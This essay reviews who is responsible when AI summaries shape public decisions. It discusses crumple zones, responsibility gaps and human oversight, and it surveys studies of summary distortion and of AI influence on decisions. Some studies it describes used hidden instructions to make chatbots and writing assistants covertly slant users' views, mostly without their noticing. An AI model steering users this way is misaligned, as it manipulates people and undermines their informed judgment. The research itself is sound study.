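One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Within two weeks,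 the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disengaged, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The missing warning misled the crew, as the absence of a flooding theme misled the councillors.

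Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she argues that the public account came to cover only those mistakes and left out the designers, managers and regulators. She limits the idea to how people, mainly in the United States, perceive blame, and leaves legal liability aside. She also says that not every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The public heard of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. An omission from a summary may also take months to emerge, which could give a committee time to look beyond the person who signed.

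The comparison also understates how much control the council leader had. The pilots had a few minutes and no say in the design of the aircraft, whereas she had months, a staff and the power to demand the letters, and she may have approved the purchase of the system. The idea of a crumple zone fits a junior officer who has to sign off forty summaries a week much better. It is meant to protect people with little control, and letting leaders use the same excuse would extend that protection to those with the most.

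### Whether anyone is responsible at all

If blaming the person who signed is unfair, perhaps nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can create this situation. He started from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means that a person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have suitable alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to her. If the machine breaks down when she uses it properly, the manufacturer is responsible.

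Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift had altered its settings in use, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building had ordered it. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

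A consultation system only partly fits this description. A language model usually doesn't retrain itself while a council is using it, although the vendor may replace it with a new version. People can predict that it will leave out some of 4,000 letters and that unusual letters are at particular risk, even if nobody can predict exactly which ones it will omit. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. The same reasoning applies to a council that buys a summarising system without asking what it tends to leave out.

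*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) offers a formal test. A decision procedure has a gap when no participant is counterfactually responsible, which roughly means that none of them could have prevented the outcome. The flood leaves no gap by this test, because the leader could have ordered a full reading, and the officer who ran the system could have asked it to list unusual comments as well as common ones. But the test is easy to satisfy, and it doesn't show that the leader should have spent 133 hours on the letters.

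Matthias discusses a case closer to the council's, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He notes that having an expert check each diagnosis would settle who is responsible, but nobody would need the program if such experts were available. A council told to have a human verify the summary is in a similar position if it lacks the staff to read its letters.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps in responsibility. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their reasons to one another, and a public accountability gap exists when a public body can't explain its decision to a forum. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't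 fulfil it. These gaps can occur separately. The scrutiny committee might find an officer negligent without learning why the system dropped the flood letter, or it might get a full explanation and find that everyone had behaved reasonably.

Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society can tolerate some gaps in culpability. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers still disagree about what it means for AI. The standard is at least as unsettled for summaries of public letters, because nobody has agreed how many omissions are too many or whether one crucial omission is worse than fifty trivial ones.

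For most interpretive uses, then, the gap in blame looks avoidable, since someone chose the system and someone could have tested it, but the gap in explanation is harder to close.

### The people who set the frame

One response is to extend responsibility to those who build, configure and buy the system. They set the frame, and unlike the councillors, they had time to think about it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research by Stavros Zouridis and colleagues into how computers changed public administration. Case managers once met citizens and used their own discretion. Digital systems reduced that discretion and moved much of it to the IT experts who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. If responsibility stays with the case manager, a forum will question someone who now decides little.

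Those who now hold discretion are hard to question. Governments often outsource the work to private companies, which don't answer to voters and may refuse to disclose how their products operate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which contractors for several American states could not or would not explain failures in systems that allocated welfare benefits. Data may also pass through several organisations, leaving a citizen unsure whom to approach about a mistake.

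Spreading responsibility also makes each share easier to deny, which political scientists call the problem of many hands. Each party can truthfully claim to have made a small and ordinary choice. The company that trained the language model had never heard of the town, and the firm that built the consultation product didn't know about the clinic. The officer who typed "give the five main themes" probably did more than anyone else to exclude a single letter about flooding, but she was following a template.

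The committee can still ask each of them about the part they controlled. The vendor should be able to describe the tests it ran for omissions. The officer can explain why she asked for five themes, and the buyers can explain what evidence they required. None of these answers explains the decision to close the street, so the leader remains responsible for it.

### Justifying the system itself

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and finds two flaws. First, people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. Second, as a result, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems, because having a human in the process makes a questionable algorithm seem safe to adopt. The policies also shift blame from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff.

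Green would therefore require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would shift the burden of proof from the overseer, who has to catch each mistake, to the agency, which would have to show in advance that the overseer can catch them.

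Oversight fails partly for mundane reasons. Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), a University of Michigan page, summarises Green's comments to the *Financial Times* that overseers work to tight schedules and have many cases to get through. That could also support an argument against him, since an employer can give people more time. Green accepts that oversight might improve, and a future arrangement could meet his evidential test. His proposal would still allow human oversight, but agencies could no longer assume that it works.

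A more awkward problem for the proposal is that staff often use AI their office has never formally adopted. Ye describes a study of Chinese newsrooms by Xiao and colleagues, who found that journalists widely used generative AI for drafting, summarising and translation but mostly kept quiet about it because they feared colleagues would think them lazy or careless. If a planning officer pastes a batch of letters into a chatbot, the council never has to justify the system. Strict rules might even encourage her to hide her use of it.

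Approving a system in advance also can't establish what happened in a particular case. Even if the council had shown that its system summarises most consultations well, the flood letter would still be missing from this summary. Someone has to answer for the closure itself, as well as for the decision to use the system.

### How a model differs from a human adviser

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. Civil servants have always decided what goes into a minister's briefing, consultants have always chosen which options to present, and rating agencies have long told investors how risky a bond is. March and Simon described uncertainty absorption in 1958, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability well before machine learning. On this view, the council should hold its leader responsible for an AI summary just as it would for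 a summary by her staff.

The comparison is weaker when the committee asks questions. An analyst who has read the letters can tell the committee whether anyone mentioned water and why she put the clinic letters under parking, though she may misremember or invent a better reason than the one she had. A language model can also give a reason, but it composes one when asked, and that reason may not match whatever led to the original grouping. The model is easier to examine in another respect, because it can be rerun, unlike an analyst. If the council kept the letters, the instruction and access to the same version of the model, it can repeat the job with "disabled access" as a heading and see what changes, though results may vary from run to run.

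Professional duty makes a bigger difference. A civil servant or an accountant is usually obliged to be candid, and sometimes to refuse, even if that displeases the person she advises. A vendor can train a model to mention doubts, and the model may do so more consistently than a nervous junior would, but the vendor can change that behaviour in the next version. The model has no duty to the council, and the vendor's duties depend on the contract and the law.

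An adviser who buries an inconvenient warning also risks her job and reputation, and knows this as she writes. The council can't discipline a model, though it can withhold payment from the vendor or end the contract. Those penalties give the vendor a reason to improve the product but have no effect on the model as it writes a particular summary. The difference is smaller with a large consultancy, where the people who wrote the advice may have moved on before anyone finds the mistake.

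Rating agencies are the best precedent for advising many bodies at once. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few firms graded mortgage securities for investors around the world, and many investors made the same mistake. But those ratings were public and identical for everyone, so critics could compare them with how the bonds performed. AI summaries are often private, and their wording differs between councils even when the same model wrote them. If councils that share a model all miss the same thing, as the five ministries could, a scrutiny committee examining one consultation would find only one missing letter, and it would normally have no power to examine other councils' consultations.

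## Tests of how models change the material they summarise

The council could compare the 4,000 letters with the summary to see how its system had changed their content. Researchers do this on a larger scale by giving a model a set of texts and measuring how its output differs from them. No decision-maker takes part, so these tests can show that a summary is gloomier or more confident than its source, but not whether anyone would decide differently after reading it.

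### Changes in tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary positive, negative or neutral. The share of summaries whose label differed from their source's, called the "framing-change fraction", averaged 21.86% across the four models and both sets of texts.

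On the reviews, three of the models changed the label in 14.5% to 16% of cases, while Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, changed it in 34.5%. The range on the interviews was narrower, from 21.9% to 26.2%. Most changes were a single step to or from neutral. Reversals between positive and negative affected at most 4% of any model's summaries.

A second measure, the primacy score, tests whether a summary draws too heavily on the start of its source. The researchers split each source into thirds and calculated how close the summary's meaning was to each, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They counted a summary as biased if its score for the first third was more than 0.05 above its score for the middle. On average, 5.94% of summaries met this definition. Some of those may have been good summaries, since people often put their main point first.

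Tone is a poor measure of framing in a case like the council's. A summary about parking and a summary about disabled access could both be neutral, so the framing-change fraction would miss the difference. It can also count a defensible summary as a distortion. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer praises a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and says she is returning it. Many readers would call that review negative, but GPT-4o-mini labelled it neutral. It labelled the summary negative, although the summary mentions both the praise and the return.

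The labelling adds errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and, independently, 8% of summaries, the two labels would differ in about 15% of cases even if every summary were faithful. The three better models scored roughly that on reviews. The errors probably aren't independent, because an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, so labelling errors are likely to have a smaller effect than this. Still, the gap between Phi-3-mini and the others is better evidence than the headline figure.

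### Attempts to prevent the changes

Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways to reduce distortion, 15 of them for summaries. Some were instructions, such as telling the model to be unbiased and preserve the tone of the source. Others made the model summarise the source's beginning, middle and end separately, shuffled the source's sentences, or made negative words less likely to appear. The table gives the share of summaries that changed the source's tone without these methods, and the lowest and highest shares with them.

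| Model | Reviews, no method | Reviews, 15 methods | Interviews, no method | Interviews, 15 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 18.9–26.6% | 22.1% | 20.9–31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 13.6–21.2% | 21.9% | 21.0–31.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 22.5–33.2% | 26.2% | 24.9–34.3% |

For summaries of reviews, every method helped Phi-3-mini and made Llama-3.2-3B worse. When Llama-3-8B summarised interviews, the instruction to be unbiased reduced changes in tone from 21.9% to 21.0%, but its primacy score rose from 4.0% to 19.7%. Only one of the 90 combinations of method, model and type of text lowered the primacy score. The paper concludes that targeted interventions can be effective. An agency would have to test any method on its own system and documents before relying on it.

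Alessa and colleagues tested the other three methods separately, by having models judge whether news items were true. A model got credit only if it judged both the real item and a falsified version correctly. For news published after the models' training data ended, asking for a confidence level with each answer raised Phi-3-mini's score from 8% to 29%, but Llama-3-8B's fell from 21% to 19%.

### Browser summaries in 2026

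All four models in that study were small or old, and people now read summaries from much stronger systems. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested three of these systems in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. In February and March 2026, they opened 13,777 American political news articles in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and used each browser's built-in summary function, as an ordinary user would.

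On average, the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article didn't confirm. In a sample the researchers read, most of the inaccuracies came from loose wording or added background, and the background was usually true. The share of supported sentences ranged from 76.6% for Chrome to 88.3% for Edge.

The summaries also tended to be less slanted and less angry than the articles. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, while almost 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one. The browsers toned down 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger and added anger to only 2.3% of those that didn't. Some of this difference may be measurement error. If the labelling model mislabels a neutral article as slanted but labels its summary correctly, a faithful summary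 will appear less slanted than the article, and the model agreed with human annotators about slant only 80% of the time.

Xia and colleagues point out that readers often use emotional tone and emphasis to judge how important or urgent something is. A calmer summary may still be an improvement for someone reading the news. But if the council's system also toned down the letters it summarised, it could produce much the same paragraph from 300 furious letters as from 300 mild ones, and the councillors would misjudge how strongly residents felt.

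The toning down was also uneven. All three browsers neutralised articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles hostile to them (41.2% against 22.6% on average), whereas the two rates for Democrats were nearly equal. The researchers' closer reading suggests that this may reflect how journalists express each stance, but readers still get less opinion favourable to Republicans than the articles contained.

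### Conclusions broader than the evidence

A summary can also keep its source's tone while overstating its findings. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three signs of this: dropping the quantity or group a result applied to, changing a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a procedure for patients with severely restricted blood flow in their legs "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called the procedure "a safe and effective treatment option".

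Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for summaries of these abstracts, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's contained one, compared with 19 of Claude 2's. Across all the abstracts, no Claude model's summaries differed significantly from the originals, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came close to doing so, with 40 generalised summaries of the medical set.

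Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion. On the medical abstracts, DeepSeek's count of such conclusions rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

Nobody has established why models generalise. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated general scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did, which may be another reason. In the 2025 tests, the newer models mostly generalised more than the older ones, but even the newer ones are now well behind the most advanced models. Xia and colleagues tested more recent systems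 but did not measure this kind of overstatement.

A broader claim isn't always false, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified each one. But a minister who reads only that a treatment works may not know to ask for whom it worked. Having a second model check the summary may not fix this. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of how well models turn research into policy briefs, models asked to verify claims often labelled overstated ones as fully supported.

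### Changing a writer's argument

Any summary has to omit something, but correcting a text's grammar should not change its argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with a human expert's feedback on each. The students had written the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them using the same feedback, so the researchers could compare their revisions with the models'.

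The models moved the essays further from the first drafts than the students did, and mostly in the same direction. This happened even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or better grammar. One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the student's conclusion, which the new reason contradicts.

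In a study from the same paper, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to a model, and about half of those used it little or not at all. Among heavy users, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without access. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret this as a failure to convey the writers' real opinions. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people without access were with theirs.

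In the third part of the paper, Abdulhai and colleagues examined real peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. For each of about 9,000 submitted papers, they compared one human review with one that detection software had classed as AI-written. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. The abstract's claim of "a full point higher" doesn't match these figures. Comments on reproducibility were more than twice as common in the AI reviews, and comments on relevance were less common. Reviewers who delegate the work may differ from those who don't, but an organiser who relied on the AI reviews would be judging papers by somewhat different criteria from those human reviewers use.

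### Minority views and political lean

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), the test closest to the council's situation, examined summaries of public comments and found that models tend to under-represent minority positions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) proposes tracing such losses by reconstructing each member of parliament's contribution from the summary, then checking whose points are missing or credited to someone else.

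Most tests of political lean use questionnaires instead of documents. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) reviews several of them. Rozado (2024) gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models, and most answered to the left of centre. Promptfoo (2025) found the same for every frontier model it tested on 2,500 political statements. Another study found that a model's position shifted with the language of the question. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also publish evaluations of their own models' even-handedness. Those results are self-reported, and the developer chooses the questions and the grading method. None of these scores measures how a model would change the content of a set of letters from residents when summarising them.

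Lucau and Voicu gave six models descriptions of 15 changes to Romanian law, asked each model for the likely official justification, and had a model score the answers against the real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 scored about 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness, and three models from Meta scored between 3.75 and 4. All six did well on standard bills, such as those that implement European Union directives, but gave plausible but baseless reasons for politically unusual ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right type of argument but supported it with wrong dates or article numbers.

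Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of context is a greater danger to legislators than a stable ideological lean. Their test covered only fifteen bills, too few to settle the question, and didn't measure lean directly. Models also scored higher for reproducing the official case for a bill, which a legislator may need help questioning.

### Sensitivity to the source's wording

A system that recommends an option can also respond to a slant already in its source. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem and three similar scenarios, each worded once as gains and once as losses. When the models had nothing else to read, all six chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

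The models could then read up to four short cards on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap between the two wordings fell from 62 points to 4. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have encouraged the safe choice whatever the wording. Among 198 students who saw the same scenarios, the gap was 19 points for decisions made after opening at most one card. That comparison is rough because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and never saw any one scenario in both wordings.

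*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and reported average susceptibility rates from 17.8% to 57.3%, with larger models generally less susceptible. The newest systems may do better still. Chandramouli and Gernand tested older models that answered directly, but they cite an experiment by Ge and colleagues (2026) in which models that reason before answering showed no framing effect. An office could easily check its own system by submitting the same case in both wordings and comparing the recommendations.

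### How similar different models' outputs are

Buying AI models from five different vendors would give the five ministries less protection against shared errors if the models behaved alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 models' answers to open-ended questions. Models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases.

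How similar models' answers are depends on how similarity is measured. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that two answers to the same question will share a language, a topic and an approximate length. Even pairs of answers with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, score about 0.70 to 0.72 on the usual similarity measure. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that models think of the same things.

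*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses a more informative scale, which compares the distance between two models' answers with the distance between repeated answers from one model. A value of 1 means that switching models changes the answer no more than rerunning the same model, and 0 means that the two models' answers are as far apart as a random pair of texts. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett (2026) found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even after allowing for differences in structure.

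These tests cover material that models invent, but the ministries need to know how often several models summarising the same letters leave out the same one. Comparing the summaries' wording doesn't show this, because two summaries could read very differently and both omit the flood warning.

### What a person would have written

People also select and distort when they summarise, so a finding that models change the tone of one text in five means little unless we know how often people do. Alessa and colleagues and Xia and colleagues compared summaries only with their sources. Abdulhai and colleagues compared models with people, but on revising essays rather than summarising, and the students were revising their own essays, so they knew what they had meant.

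Peters and Chin-Yee made the most direct comparison between experts' and models' summaries. They had three models summarise 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, while the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Summaries can therefore be short without overgeneralising. But these experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more.

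*Not too long do read* (2025) tested very short summaries of scientific papers. Most models exceeded the intended length and generally mentioned fewer specific names and terms for their length than human writers did. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites research finding that people's summaries draw deeper inferences, while models mostly paraphrase. If that holds for consultations, a human analyst may interpret the letters more than a model does, and so may notice a legal question that the clinic letters raise or mistakenly read one into them.

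Using a model to judge such comparisons can bias the result. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* cites evidence that models give higher scores to text resembling their own, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found only limited agreement between standard models' and people's ratings of the same summaries.

The council would also have to decide which person to compare its system with. A medical expert summarising one article has a much easier job than a planning officer with a week to read 4,000 letters, and two officers wouldn't produce the same themes. The council could ask several officers to summarise the same 200 letters, then check whether the system's summary differs from the officers' summaries more than those differ from one another. If some officers chose parking and others chose disabled access, the system's choice of parking would fall within the normal range.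 The councillors would also learn, before voting, that the letters supported another reading.

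## Experiments on people who decide with AI help

Finding out whether a summary about parking would produce a different vote from one about disabled access requires giving people the summaries and recording what they decide. Researchers have run many experiments on people who decide with AI help, but most participants were members of the public or students, and most used scores, chatbots or writing tools instead of briefings.

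AI help can change a decision in three ways that are easy to confuse. A councillor may vote for a weekend closure because the system recommended it, without changing her mind about anything else. The system may persuade her that the closure would ruin local shops. Or it may reframe the problem, so that she believes the same facts as before but gives more weight to parking and less to disabled access.

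Following AI advice, persuasion and reframing can all lead to the same vote, so researchers can't tell them apart just by comparing votes with and without AI. They can detect following by giving some people wrong advice and counting how often those people take it. They can detect persuasion by asking people what they believe. Reframing is harder to show because researchers need evidence that people with the same beliefs about the facts decided differently.

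### A risk score with no recommendation

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) recruited 2,140 Americans online and showed them short profiles of either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for a government home-improvement loan. Half the participants also saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, or that the applicant would default. The estimate was a percentage and came with no recommended decision.

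A quarter of the participants estimated the risk. The rest decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. Nobody did both, because asking people for an estimate would have made them think about risk. So Green and Chen used the average estimate for each profile as the deciders' perceived risk, and calculated it separately for people who saw the score and people who didn't. If the score only improved people's estimates, the same perceived risk should have led to the same decisions in both groups.

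In the loans setting, seeing the score cut participants' average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. According to the researchers' simulation, the rejection rate should then have fallen from about 22% to 15%, but it stayed at about 23%. At a perceived risk of 30%, participants who had seen the score rejected 18.8% of applicants, compared with 8.7% for those who hadn't.

In the bail setting, the risk score made decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk. At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points, and at 60% it rose by 8.7 points. The overall detention rate fell slightly, but more for white defendants than for Black defendants. Green and Chen estimate that the change in how people weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 points. They regard such changes as shifts in public policy made without debate.

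The participants didn't seem to notice the score's effect on their priorities. Afterwards, those who had seen a score said risk should count for less in such decisions than the other participants said it should. Decision-makers asked in an inquiry whether a score had changed their priorities could therefore answer sincerely but wrongly.

The scores also improved people's risk estimates, as their supporters expect. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the quality of the estimates rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loan applicants. Bail decisions also became slightly more accurate, if judged purely as predictions. Loan decisions became slightly less accurate, even though the estimates for loan applicants had improved more.

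The design's weak point is that different people made the estimates and the decisions. Those who estimated risk could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy, so they may have paid more attention to the score than those who made decisions. If many of the people deciding on loans ignored it, the rejection rate would have stayed near 22%, and their inattention would have looked like extra caution in the analysis. They can't all have ignored it, because applicants whose estimated risk fell further also did better relative to the others. But some inattention could explain part of the effect. The bail result is less open to this objection because the score changed the detention rate as well as the estimates.

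### Scores shown to judges

The participants in that experiment were laypeople who spent about 19 minutes on the task, whereas judges have training, colleagues and a reputation to protect. But Green and Chen cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as laypeople, and they describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in a hypothetical case. A risk score made those judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment didn't record how risky the judges thought each defendant was, so they may have changed their estimates or kept them and given risk more weight.

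*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) is one of the few studies to use real cases. Researchers gave a judge a pretrial safety score in some randomly chosen cases and withheld it in others. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This result counts against any simple claim that officials defer to algorithms, although other judges may respond differently.

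The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, an article on Albright's research, points out that nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court. A judge may, however, learn that releasing someone was a mistake. This imbalance, which online tasks lack, may push judges towards harsher decisions. A score that shows only the risk of release could strengthen that tendency, while an explicit recommendation to release might weaken it. Albright therefore argues that researchers should measure the effects of predictions and recommendations separately.

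### A conversation with a slanted chatbot

A chatbot can discuss the whole decision instead of just giving a score. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor. Each participant divided money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, submitted the budget to a chatbot for comment, discussed it and made a final allocation. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants didn't know which version they had.

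Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education funding by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7. They added 5.5 points to veterans' services and 3.0 to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and added 5.0 to education and 3.4 to welfare. In the budget results, the average changes were largest among people whose chatbot opposed their views. This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that people shifted even more when the chatbot shared their politics.

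Participants also gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), before and after asking the chatbot about them. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats moved in whichever direction their chatbot leaned. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral chatbot had already moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. A system that isn't instructed to persuade can therefore still change opinions, at least when people know little about the subject.

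Fisher and colleagues then used GPT-4 to classify the chatbots' persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and the aspects they emphasised. The techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority, did not differ significantly between the chatbots, although the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The emphasis clearly differed, with the conservative chatbot talking about "the safety of our citizens" and the liberal one about "a more equitable society".

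This makes reframing a plausible explanation for the budget changes, but not the only one. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's politics, not the aspects it emphasised, and 48% of participants asked for its opinion on the budget. Some of them may have followed its advice. Others may have come to believe, for example, that police spending prevents more crime than they had thought. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to ask participants what they believed each kind of spending would achieve.

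The experiment used GPT-3.5, now an old model, with a strong and deliberate slant, and it measured only immediate effects. It compared the slanted chatbots with a neutral chatbot, not a human adviser. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence, so a partisan human aide might have influenced the mayors just as much.

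Commercial models may also have budget priorities that nobody deliberately gave them. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average the models gave pensions about 15%, whereas European countries spend 40% to 45% of their social budgets on them. Part of the gap probably arises because the twelve areas included education, justice and the environment, which the reference figures for social spending mostly leave out. Departing from current spending also isn't necessarily a mistake. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether an official who consulted one of these models would move money out of pensions.

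### Writing help with a slant

Officials often form a view while drafting a report. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI writing assistant can influence the views people form as they write. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

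People with an assistant were about twice as likely as people without one to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting whatever it suggested. The assistant's slant affected hurried writers most, but it also affected those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post.

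A later survey asked participants for their own opinions. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. These effects are small by the standards of psychology, but they came from a few minutes of writing. Most participants saw no imbalance in the suggestions. Even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% noticed its slant.

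The unaided group had no assistant at all, so comparing it with the other groups mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of getting help. But the two opposite slants pushed opinions in opposite directions, which help alone couldn't have done. A more serious limitation is that the researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions before the writing task. They left this out because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it.

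Jakesch and colleagues do not establish how the assistant changed people's minds. It may have supplied new arguments, but then its influence should have grown as people wrote, and it was already visible in their first sentence. Participants may have wanted to go along with the assistant, but their comments showed little sign of that. Or they may have inferred their opinions from what they found themselves writing.

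Two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, support the last explanation. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position and that most participants were unaware of its slant. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. The topics were more contentious this time and, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes.

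The successor study also compared writing with slanted AI suggestions to reading ready-made arguments. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more, and that warnings about the slant did not prevent the change. The difference suggests that the arguments were not the only cause. An officer who drafts a committee report with an AI assistant may therefore be swayed more by the assistant's slant than a councillor who reads the finished report.

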